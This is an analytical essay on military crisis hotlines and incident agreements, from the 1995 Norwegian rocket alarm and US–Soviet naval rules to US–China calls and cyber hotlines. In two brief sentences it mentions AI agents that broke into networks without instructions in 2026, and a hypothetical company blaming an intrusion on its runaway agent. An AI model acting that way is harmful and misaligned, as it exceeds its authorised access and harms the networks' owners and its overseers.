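The rocket took off from Andøya, in northern Norway, on 25 January 1995. Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the country's north-west, saw an object they could not identify. Its path resembled that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. A single missile could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, but Russian planners had considered that an attacker might first explode one warhead at high altitude to blind the radars, then launch the main attack.

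The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert went to a general on duty, who decided to pass it to the highest level. President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal linking him to his commanders, came on. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time to contact the defence minister and the generals, and that they had tracked the rocket together. Within minutes, the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, towards the Norwegian islands of Spitsbergen.

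The public confusion lasted longer. Reports that Russia had shot down an incoming missile, citing the Moscow news agency Interfax, began to arrive at 13:46 London time. Journalists called the British defence ministry, and a Pentagon spokesman said he had only "reports of reports". Interfax corrected the story at 14:52. Five days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Norway had followed the normal procedure and that the alert had been a misunderstanding.

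### How close it came

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, said there had been no danger at all. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects both opinions and many in between.

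The accounts disagree about whether the alert reached Russia's missile forces. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the warning system had activated the nuclear briefcase automatically and that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. If Sokov is right, the briefcase's activation shows only that the radars had detected something, not that anyone was about to order an attack.

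A Russian launch order required several further steps. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out the procedure that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and classifies it, for example as a single target or a massive launch.
2. The General Staff checks the alarm and connects the country's leaders in a conference call.
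3. If they agree, the leaders send a preliminary command, which makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

No public account suggests that Yeltsin did anything beyond the conference call. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even if a single missile had exploded, because they might have assumed it was an accident.

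Podvig also doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He told Russia Matters that it probably went no higher than the command of the early-warning forces, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the following day. He rated the incident three out of ten for danger. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he complained to Interfax that the media were always calling it weak. The officers who ran the warning network also had a motive, because another branch of the armed forces was trying to take it over. But Russia has never officially disclosed what happened, so Podvig's version remains an informed guess.

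Whatever Yeltsin's role was, the alarm went off because nobody passed on Norway's message. The message was accurate, and Norway had sent it six weeks early to a government that had no particular reason to disbelieve it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the risk reduction centre in the Ministry of Defence would have delivered it to the right people. That seems likely, because delivering such notices was the centre's job, but someone there would still have had to tell the radar crews.

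A repeat of the 1995 alarm could be more dangerous. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has said that it may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, without waiting for them to land. Podvig thinks the statement may be partly meant to keep attackers guessing, and that the underlying procedure has probably not changed much.

### Routine traffic, and what survived 2022

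The centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3. It had done the same in October 1973 without telling Brezhnev, but this time the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, told Moscow through the American centre that the alert was "not directed at Russia". He used the centre because the military line in the Pentagon was out of action. The message was easy to believe because Russian officials could see the reason for the alert on television.

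Most of the traffic is routine. The two countries' centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. By 1997 the American centre was handling 15,000 a year under nearly 20 agreements, many of them with other countries. It has since also taken on cyber incidents. Staff in Washington and Moscow test the line every two hours.

The largest exchange with Russia in recent years came from New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It required each side to tell the other when it moved, built or destroyed missiles and bombers. Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, and Zhukov obtained the figures from the centre's director.

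| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, yet both sides sent more notices that year than in 2021. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that such numbers do not prove that the centres make war less likely, but the numbers do show that clerks and officers kept doing this work while their governments were barely speaking.

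The notices did not remove every worry. When President Putin announced a special state of readiness for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the invasion, Washington postponed a missile test, evidently because it did not want to rely on the usual notice being enough. The centres also could do nothing about Russia's nuclear threats, which were deliberate.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping that Russia would return, and then stopped. The treaty expired in February 2026. Both governments had said in 2023 that they would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still describes that agreement as a model of how technical cooperation can survive extreme political tension. Washington and Moscow had also agreed on a more ambitious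 plan, a joint centre where their officers would share early-warning data, but disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust prevented it from opening.

In June 2023, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France notify one another of missile launches. China already has such an agreement with Russia, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect Beijing to need persuading because it is not used to letting officials exchange routine messages with foreigners without constant supervision.

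## Naval incident agreements and the US–China military lines

For about a decade before 1972, American and Soviet crews harassed one another at sea, and a captain might have only seconds to judge whether a bomber flying at his ship was about to attack. The two navies then agreed on rules that made such encounters rarer. Washington and Beijing have copied parts of that agreement since 1998 and added telephone lines, but in several crises Chinese officials have not taken American calls.

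### The agreement of 1972

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how American and Soviet crews in the 1960s flew low over each other's ships, bumped them on purpose, shone searchlights at their bridges and aimed real weapons at them in mock attacks. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan while it was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. A year later, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water, killing everyone on board. A Soviet commander who knew only that his bomber had disappeared beside an American carrier could easily have believed that the Americans had shot it down.

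The United States had proposed talks two months before that crash, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs settled the text in two sessions of nine days each, away from publicity. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

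The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build or where it could send them. Diplomats call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, because it makes behaviour easier to read without limiting arms. These were its main rules:

- Ships near each other must stay well clear, and must not hinder the other side's formations or ships that are launching aircraft.
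- Ships watching the other fleet must keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch or drop objects towards the other side's ships, light up a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics above it.
- Each side must warn sailors and pilots in advance of anything dangerous it plans to do on the high seas.

The ban on mock attacks did the most to prevent misperception. When crews regularly aimed their guns at each other for practice, a captain could not easily tell practice from a real attack. If both navies obeyed the ban, a gun turning towards a ship was much stronger evidence that an attack was coming, but this also made a breach more alarming than before.

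"Well clear" is vague. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but Pedrozo says the Americans refused. A fixed distance would have been easier to check but would also have kept American ships and aircraft farther from the Soviet forces they were observing.

The navies also use coded signals, so that crews don't need a common language. FAS (2009) gives examples from an American naval instruction. "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "TX2" means that it is monitoring sea pollution. "ZL3" means that a crew received a signal but did not understand it, which is useful because a captain who gets no reply cannot tell whether the other crew is confused or refusing to comply.

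If one navy thought the other had broken the rules, it could complain through the naval attachés, the officers each country posts to its embassy in the other's capital. Delegations from the two navies met every year to review the latest incidents. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it rather than career diplomats.

The first yearly review led the two governments to extend the agreement to merchant ships in 1973. According to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016), Admiral Alekseyev of the Soviet delegation told people in Washington that he trusted his American counterpart completely, although their rapport had begun with a lie. Later meetings gave better reasons for trust. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, said that a Soviet admiral admitted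 that a pilot had broken the agreement and promised to punish him. Such an admission is more convincing than a denial because it embarrasses the side that makes it, and it was easier to make with no journalists present.

### How much the agreement achieved

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. These figures depend on what counts as an incident. Bogart's review *Incidents at Sea* says that David Winkler's history of these encounters lists about 250 of them. At 100 a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so the two counts must be based on different definitions.

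Détente, the improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, also makes the fall in incidents hard to interpret. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first limits on nuclear weapons at the same summit, and both had reasons to want their captains to avoid confrontations at sea.

Later years offer weak evidence that détente was not the only reason incidents fell. The Naval Historical Foundation says there were substantially fewer incidents in the agreement's first decade than before it. That decade ended more than two years after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, when détente was over. If détente had been the only cause, harassment should have returned to its old level by then, although a rise at the end might not show in a figure for the whole decade.

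Submarines offer another comparison, because the agreement has almost no rules for them when submerged. In March 1984, a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993, when relations were much better than under Nixon. Good relations therefore did not prevent accidents where there were few rules. But submarine crews try not to be noticed, so similar rules might not have helped them. The agreement probably accounts for a good part of the fall in surface incidents, but the evidence does not show how much.

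In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo says there were no serious incidents, thanks partly to the agreement. However, *A Tale of Two Fleets*, a 2004 article by Lyle Goldstein and Yuri Zhukov, describes Soviet ships using the American carriers as targets in exercises, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on mock attacks. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argued in a talk at the Wilson Center that the agreement merely changed the form of the two countries' confrontation without easing tension between them. That is a fair description of October 1973, but having fewer collisions is still an improvement.

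Rules and signals could not prevent a deliberate collision in the Black Sea in 1988. On 12 February, the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. Moscow said foreign warships needed permission to pass, and Washington had sent the ships to challenge that claim. Two Soviet frigates rammed them after one warned by radio that it had orders to do so. Each side understood what the other was doing and why. They disagreed about the law, and the dispute ended in September 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted that warships did not need permission.

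The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries that made such agreements with Moscow. The American agreement stayed in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. In April 2016, Russian jets repeatedly flew past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once within an estimated 30 feet, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). The agreement was 44 years old by then, so the pilots presumably knew they were breaking its rules. Two months later, the United States and Russia reaffirmed the agreement at a meeting in Naples, and they were still holding yearly reviews in 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

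### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Like the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, theirs provided for yearly meetings, but it left out the signalling system. The two governments also opened a direct line between their presidents that year, and their defence ministries have since added a telephone link and signed two memoranda.

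| Arrangement | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Regular meetings of officers to discuss incidents | No signals or detailed rules of conduct |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Secure calls between the defence ministries | Neither side has to answer |
| Memorandum on notification, 2014 | Voluntary notice of major military activities | Each side decides what to announce |
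| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 | Rules for ships and, since 2015, aircraft | Not legally binding, and covers only the armed forces |

Some American and Chinese experts wanted a full incidents-at-sea agreement. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations for the 1998 agreement, opposed a full agreement. He thought it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige by treating it as America's equal, and that Beijing would use any new negotiations to demand limits on American surveillance.

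He also pointed out that Washington and Moscow both wanted their warships to move freely around the world, while Washington and Beijing disagree about what navies may do off the Chinese coast. China says it can restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States says it can gather intelligence there without China's permission.

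Many of the vessels involved do not belong to a navy. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing. When that failed, they stopped in front of the *Impeccable* and forced it into an emergency stop. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have applied to the cargo ships.

The 2014 rules did not end dangerous encounters. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* discusses the near-collision of the American destroyer *Decatur* and a Chinese warship in 2018. In October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Chinese officials blamed the American flights. The Pentagon's count depends on what American officials considered risky, but such a large and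 sudden rise looks more like a policy than a series of mistakes.

### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton said the bombing was an accident and tried to call President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May. By then, crowds had attacked the American embassy in Beijing and the Chinese government had suspended military contacts.

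An earlier call might have calmed Jiang, but Clinton would have had trouble convincing him that the bombing was an accident. The United States said the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, had located it wrongly on a map and had then checked the target against databases that still showed the Chinese embassy at an old address. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, took this account to Beijing in June, and the Chinese government rejected it. Chinese officials found it hard to believe that such a capable military had made such a basic error. An AI company that blamed an intrusion on its own runaway agent might meet the same disbelief.

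On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot disappeared at sea, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, telephoned Chinese officials but got no answer. He met an assistant foreign minister about 12 hours after the collision. China held the crew for eleven days and released them after the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

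The governments blamed each other's pilots, and a faster call would not have settled who was right. Jiang depended on reports from his own armed forces, which had reasons to blame the Americans. But Prueher wanted to know whether the crew were safe, and a duty officer could have told him that before anyone decided who was to blame. The maritime consultation agreement did not help that day either. The two sides did not use it to discuss the collision until September, at a special meeting in Guam.

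### General Milley's calls

In autumn 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Relations were bad, an American election was approaching, and the press had reported that the United States might use drones to strike Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. On 29 October, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that Mark Esper, the US defence secretary, had denied the reports through military channels.

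The next day, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's 2021 book *Peril*, Milley told Li that the American government was stable and was not going to attack, and that if it ever did, he would call ahead. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, to say that the United States was steady despite appearances.

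Milley's calls are the clearest case of an American officer using a US–China line to correct a specific false belief. If US intelligence was right, Chinese leaders feared an American attack that was not going to happen. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack, and that other officials had known about the calls and listened to them.

It is much harder to say whether Li believed him. No Chinese record of his reaction is public, and Milley could have made the same denial even if it were false. Milley's promise to give warning added little, since a president planning a surprise would be unlikely to let his senior general reveal it. Milley had known Li for several years, which may have helped. According to Woodward and Costa, Milley also persuaded the American commander in the Pacific to postpone exercises that China might have found threatening.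 Chinese intelligence could check that for itself. But there is no public evidence that China was preparing to act on its fear, so the calls cannot be credited with preventing a war.

### Taiwan and the balloon

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China, which claims the island, held large military exercises around it. On 5 August, the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, including the maritime consultations. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing also suspended the hotline, but the foreign ministry's list did not mention it. American officials said at the time that Chinese commanders were not returning their calls. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman responded to criticism of the cancellations by saying that the United States had caused the tension and that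 communication required sincerity.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Five days later, its defence ministry said that the "irresponsible" American response had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

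China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. American officials said it was built for spying, and a call would probably not have changed their view. They were less sure that Beijing had meant to send it over the United States. Milley later said that winds had probably pushed it there, and that American intelligence agencies believed it had sent no information back to China. President Biden said Xi had not known where it was. If so, officials in Beijing may have needed time to find out what had happened. They could have told Austin so, but this would have contradicted the official account of a civilian accident.

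### Why calls go unanswered

Some analysts attribute the silence to how China makes decisions. Its leaders like to agree among themselves before they speak to a foreign government, and an officer who answers without instructions takes a personal risk. The Chinese defence minister mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops, so he may have little to say until others have decided. This explanation fits Prueher's 12-hour wait and perhaps Jiang's week of silence. It fits the balloon incident less well, because China quickly decided to decline the call. Collective leadership can also act quickly. In June 1967, Kosygin answered President Johnson's question about Syria in 33 minutes, although he shared power with the rest of the Politburo.

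Chinese officials themselves more often object to what American forces do. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters. Zhang Tuosheng, a Chinese security researcher who wrote about the 2001 collision in *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), saw frequent American surveillance near the coast as the root of that crisis, though he also wanted better communication between the militaries. In this view, a hotline makes it safer for the United States to continue operations that China wants it to end.

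Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one American surveillance flight in 10,000 ends in a collision and that the United States makes 1,000 flights a year. China can then expect a collision about once every ten years. If better rules and a reliable hotline halve the risk of each flight, and the United States responds by flying twice as often, China can expect as many collisions as before and twice as much surveillance.

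The argument holds only if fear of a collision deters American flights, but the United States resumed them within about six weeks of losing the use of its EP-3. The argument also doesn't explain why China signed the 2014 rules, or why Jiang didn't take a call about a bombed embassy. But it may explain why China is reluctant to make the lines work as well as the United States would like. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) quotes a Chinese military statement that welcomes communication as a way to avoid misperception but opposes "close-in reconnaissance and harassment".

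A third explanation is that Beijing uses the lines to bargain. Washington has usually been more eager to talk, so China can punish it by refusing talks and reward it by resuming them. The cancellations of August 2022 fit this explanation best. China announced them in a public list in response to a political visit, so they were clearly deliberate, and it cancelled talks on drugs and climate change along with the military ones. Refusing to talk also leaves Chinese leaders with fewer ways to explain their own actions in an emergency.

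American officials tend to say that rivals most need a communication line when they trust each other least. Chinese officials often reply that a government should first show respect for China's interests, and that useful communication will follow. Past incidents have also contributed to Chinese distrust. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, but Washington refused to apologise. A Chinese official who remembers the *Yinhe* and the 1999 US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade has some reason to doubt that an American caller has the facts right, even if the caller is sincere.

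None of the three explanations fits every case, and all three can be true at once. A slow process gives critics of the United States time to argue for silence, and leaders may then find silence useful. Li Zuocheng took both of Milley's calls, which suggests that Chinese officials are more willing to answer when they want to hear what the caller has to say.

### Contacts since November 2023

At their November 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and to discuss AI. Within weeks, American officers reported fewer risky intercepts, although the regular maritime meetings had not yet resumed. Xi's government had apparently told its pilots to be more careful, which again suggests that the earlier intercepts were deliberate. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* says the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since.

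In November 2024, China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, calls this the first breakdown in a year. The Chinese defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This time, Beijing refused one meeting but did not cancel the whole set of talks.

In autumn 2025, Dong and Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, agreed to set up military channels, although several already existed on paper. Contacts became more frequent in 2026. Officers held maritime talks in Hawaii in May, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, met Yang Zhibin, the general responsible for the Taiwan Strait, in Canada around the start of September. Xi's visit to Washington that month produced the AI incident channel. China announced afterwards that the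 two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman calls it the group's fourth meeting. Another round of maritime talks was held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese commentator Song Zhongping argues that the two militaries need to keep refining their rules because an unintended incident could have wider consequences.

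The memorandum has progressed more slowly. Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarises reporting by the South China Morning Post, says Beijing is keen to sign, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described the two militaries as still working on it in early December. Kommersant also reports that experts consider the existing arrangements suitable for accidental collisions but inadequate for a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

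## Cyber hotlines and the 2015 US–China agreement

Cyber intrusions are harder to attribute than collisions between warships. A government may need months to identify who broke into its computers, and the government it suspects can deny responsibility. The United States set up hotlines for cyber incidents with Russia in 2013 and with China in 2015. It used the Russian hotline in 2016 to complain about interference in an American election. The Chinese hotline was part of an agreement to stop stealing trade secrets.

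### Finding the intruder

Attribution means working out who was responsible for an intrusion. FireEye, an American security company that tracked Chinese hackers, explained its method in *Redline Drawn* (2016). Its analysts never had a "smoking gun", so they accumulated small clues: how well funded an operation seemed, whether its tools were rare or freely available, the language settings in the malicious software, the hours the intruders worked and what they looked for. Intruders can fake some of these clues to frame another country, but FireEye thought they usually made mistakes that exposed the deception.

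Tracing an attack to a country does not show who ordered it. The Chinese groups FireEye studied included soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, and during a territorial dispute the volunteers' attacks could look just like the government's. When Beijing denied ordering an attack, it might therefore be telling the truth, but it could also lie with little risk of anyone proving it. AI agents can also break into networks without instructions, as some did in 2026, and in those cases no human chose the target.

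Investigators can also identify the right culprit but misread the purpose. In June 2016, the Washington Post reported that Russian government hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, most of the officials it interviewed first heard of the intrusion from the press and took it for ordinary spying. Hardly any had considered that Russia might publish what it stole. The day after the Post's report, a self-proclaimed lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0 began publishing the stolen material. The Senate committee says that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, controlled this persona.

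The US government publicly blamed Russia for the email thefts on 7 October, nearly four months after the newspaper had. Intelligence agencies needed time to agree on how confident they were, and the White House feared looking partisan or undermining voters' trust in the election. Even then, the government said that most of the scanning of state election systems came from servers operated by a Russian company, but did not yet attribute it to the Russian government. A hotline could have carried the accusation within minutes, but most of the delay came before Washington had decided what to say.

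### The links of June 2013

Presidents Obama and Putin had agreed on three links three years earlier. Their joint statement, published by The White House (2013), gave one aim as reducing "the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict". A fact sheet, The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, describes what each link was for:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
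- The nuclear risk reduction centres would carry formal questions about serious incidents.
- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council if an incident became a crisis.

The two militaries also exchanged unclassified strategy papers, and a joint working group first met that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

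The arrangement suited a case where Americans traced an attack on a power company to a Russian server but did not know who was using it. Washington could ask about it through the centres, the technical teams could compare evidence, and Russian police could look for the culprit. This would work only if the Russian government was not responsible for the attack and was willing to help.

### The warnings of 2016

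Washington had already warned Moscow several times before it used the new cyber channel. CIA director John Brennan raised the interference with the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, on 4 August. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September, with only their interpreters present. On 7 October, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter for Putin that threatened severe economic consequences. The Russians denied everything each time, and Putin accused the United States of interfering in Russian elections. His reply to the letter also mentioned that Russia was a nuclear power.

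On 31 October, eight days before the vote, Washington sent a message through the risk reduction centres. An official told NBC News that the message said "international law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". Wiener Zeitung's *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente* reports that the senders used a template designed for crises. NBC called the system the "Red Phone", but it carries emails and attachments, and Lawfare notes that it is separate from the leaders' hotline.

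Officials disagreed about what the choice of channel meant. Rice told the Senate committee that it was not an escalation, because Russian officials often complained that Washington ignored the proper channels. Another senior official, quoted by Lawfare, said using this channel "was part of the messaging". If the Americans meant to signal alarm, that conflicted with the system's main advantage, which is that its messages are routine.

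The Senate committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The first American message referred to the accusations of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems, and Washington later added technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity. An innocent government and a guilty one would both have said this, so the denial did not help Washington judge whether Russia was responsible. Moscow could have made the denial more convincing by obtaining the Russian company's records and showing who had rented the servers.

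Members of Obama's team believed the warnings had worked. Rice said they saw no new hacking before the election, and that Russia had already stolen the emails WikiLeaks was still publishing. Avril Haines, her deputy, thought Obama's warning to Putin had deterred Russia from tampering with the vote itself.

Russian activity continued after the warnings. The committee later found that GRU hackers had examined county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the vote, the GRU sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. Russian influence operations on social media also continued. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity". Russia might have done more without them, but nobody outside its government knows whether it had planned to. Washington had not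 detected the continuing activity, and misread the apparent lull as evidence that its warnings had succeeded.

### A pledge under threat of sanctions

The main American complaint about Chinese hacking was the theft of company secrets. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant publicly identified a Chinese army unit that it said had been stealing from foreign companies for years. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against people who stole trade secrets by hacking. By September, newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, nine days before President Xi's visit to the White House, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's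 September 2015 State Visit*.

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place when he announced the deal (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015).

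The pledge left both governments free to spy for national security, which made a breach hard to prove. In one intrusion between August 2015 and March 2016, a Chinese group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. FireEye noted that such data could help an army, a spy agency or a business competitor, and that an investigator could not be sure which without seeing how the thieves used it. Because the pledge included the word "knowingly", Beijing could also say that hackers had acted without its knowledge.

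The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, subject to their own laws, and to update each other on their investigations. Ministers would lead a dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded. The hotline was for disputes about these requests, so it was more like a line for following up overdue police inquiries than like the leaders' hotline. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* records meetings in December 2015 and June 2016, at which officials agreed guidelines for requests and practised with simulated incidents. In August 2016, eleven months after the summit, China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was working.

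### Why Chinese intrusions fell

In June 2016, FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It found that they had broken into victims' networks 262 times since early 2013. Of these compromises, 182 were on American organisations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries. According to Segal, FireEye's monthly count of active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

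In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers say China appeared to be keeping its 2015 promise. FireEye was more cautious because the decline in espionage had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

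| Possible cause | Date | Could it have started the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports on Chinese hacking units | From February 2013 | Yes, after a delay |
| Xi's tighter control of cyber forces | From February 2014 | Yes |
| US charges against five officers | May 2014 | Yes |
| Reports of planned sanctions | August–September 2015 | No |
| Obama–Xi agreement | September 2015 | No |
| Better concealment, or new targets | Unknown | Yes, but hacking may not have fallen as much as the count |

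Xi had his own reasons to restrain the hackers. He was fighting corruption, including the private use of state resources, and wanted firmer central control of the armed forces. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* adds that some groups attacking American companies were also attacking Chinese ones, and may have been building economic power outside Beijing's control. In December 2015, Xi put military hacking under a new Strategic Support Force. This came too late to explain why the attacks began to decline, but it continued changes already under way.

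Concealment is harder to rule out because FireEye could count only what it detected. If Chinese groups entered 100 networks every month but FireEye's chance of noticing each intrusion dropped from 60% to 9%, its monthly count would fall from 60 to 9 with no change in the hacking. Such a drop in detection seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, since FireEye saw no coordinated change in the groups' methods, and one group used the same tools and infrastructure from mid-2014 to June 2016. But the groups that hid best would be missing from FireEye's data.

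Some hackers may have switched to targets in other countries. Segal cites the Russian company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Russia is not on FireEye's list of countries where it found compromises, so FireEye's count would have missed such a shift.

The fall was probably at least partly real, and American pressure probably contributed to it, but it began before the agreement, which can therefore explain only the later part. The hotline can't explain any of the fall, because China did not announce that the hotline was working until after FireEye's data ended.

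### The pledge after 2017

The two governments restated the pledge in October 2017, but the Trump administration soon accused China of breaking it. In a March 2018 memorandum, President Trump said that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018). The Office of the US Trade Representative reached the same conclusion that month. According to Asia Times, its report noted that the Chinese government denied any role. In November, the office said that the thefts had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, FreightWaves' *USTR* reported.

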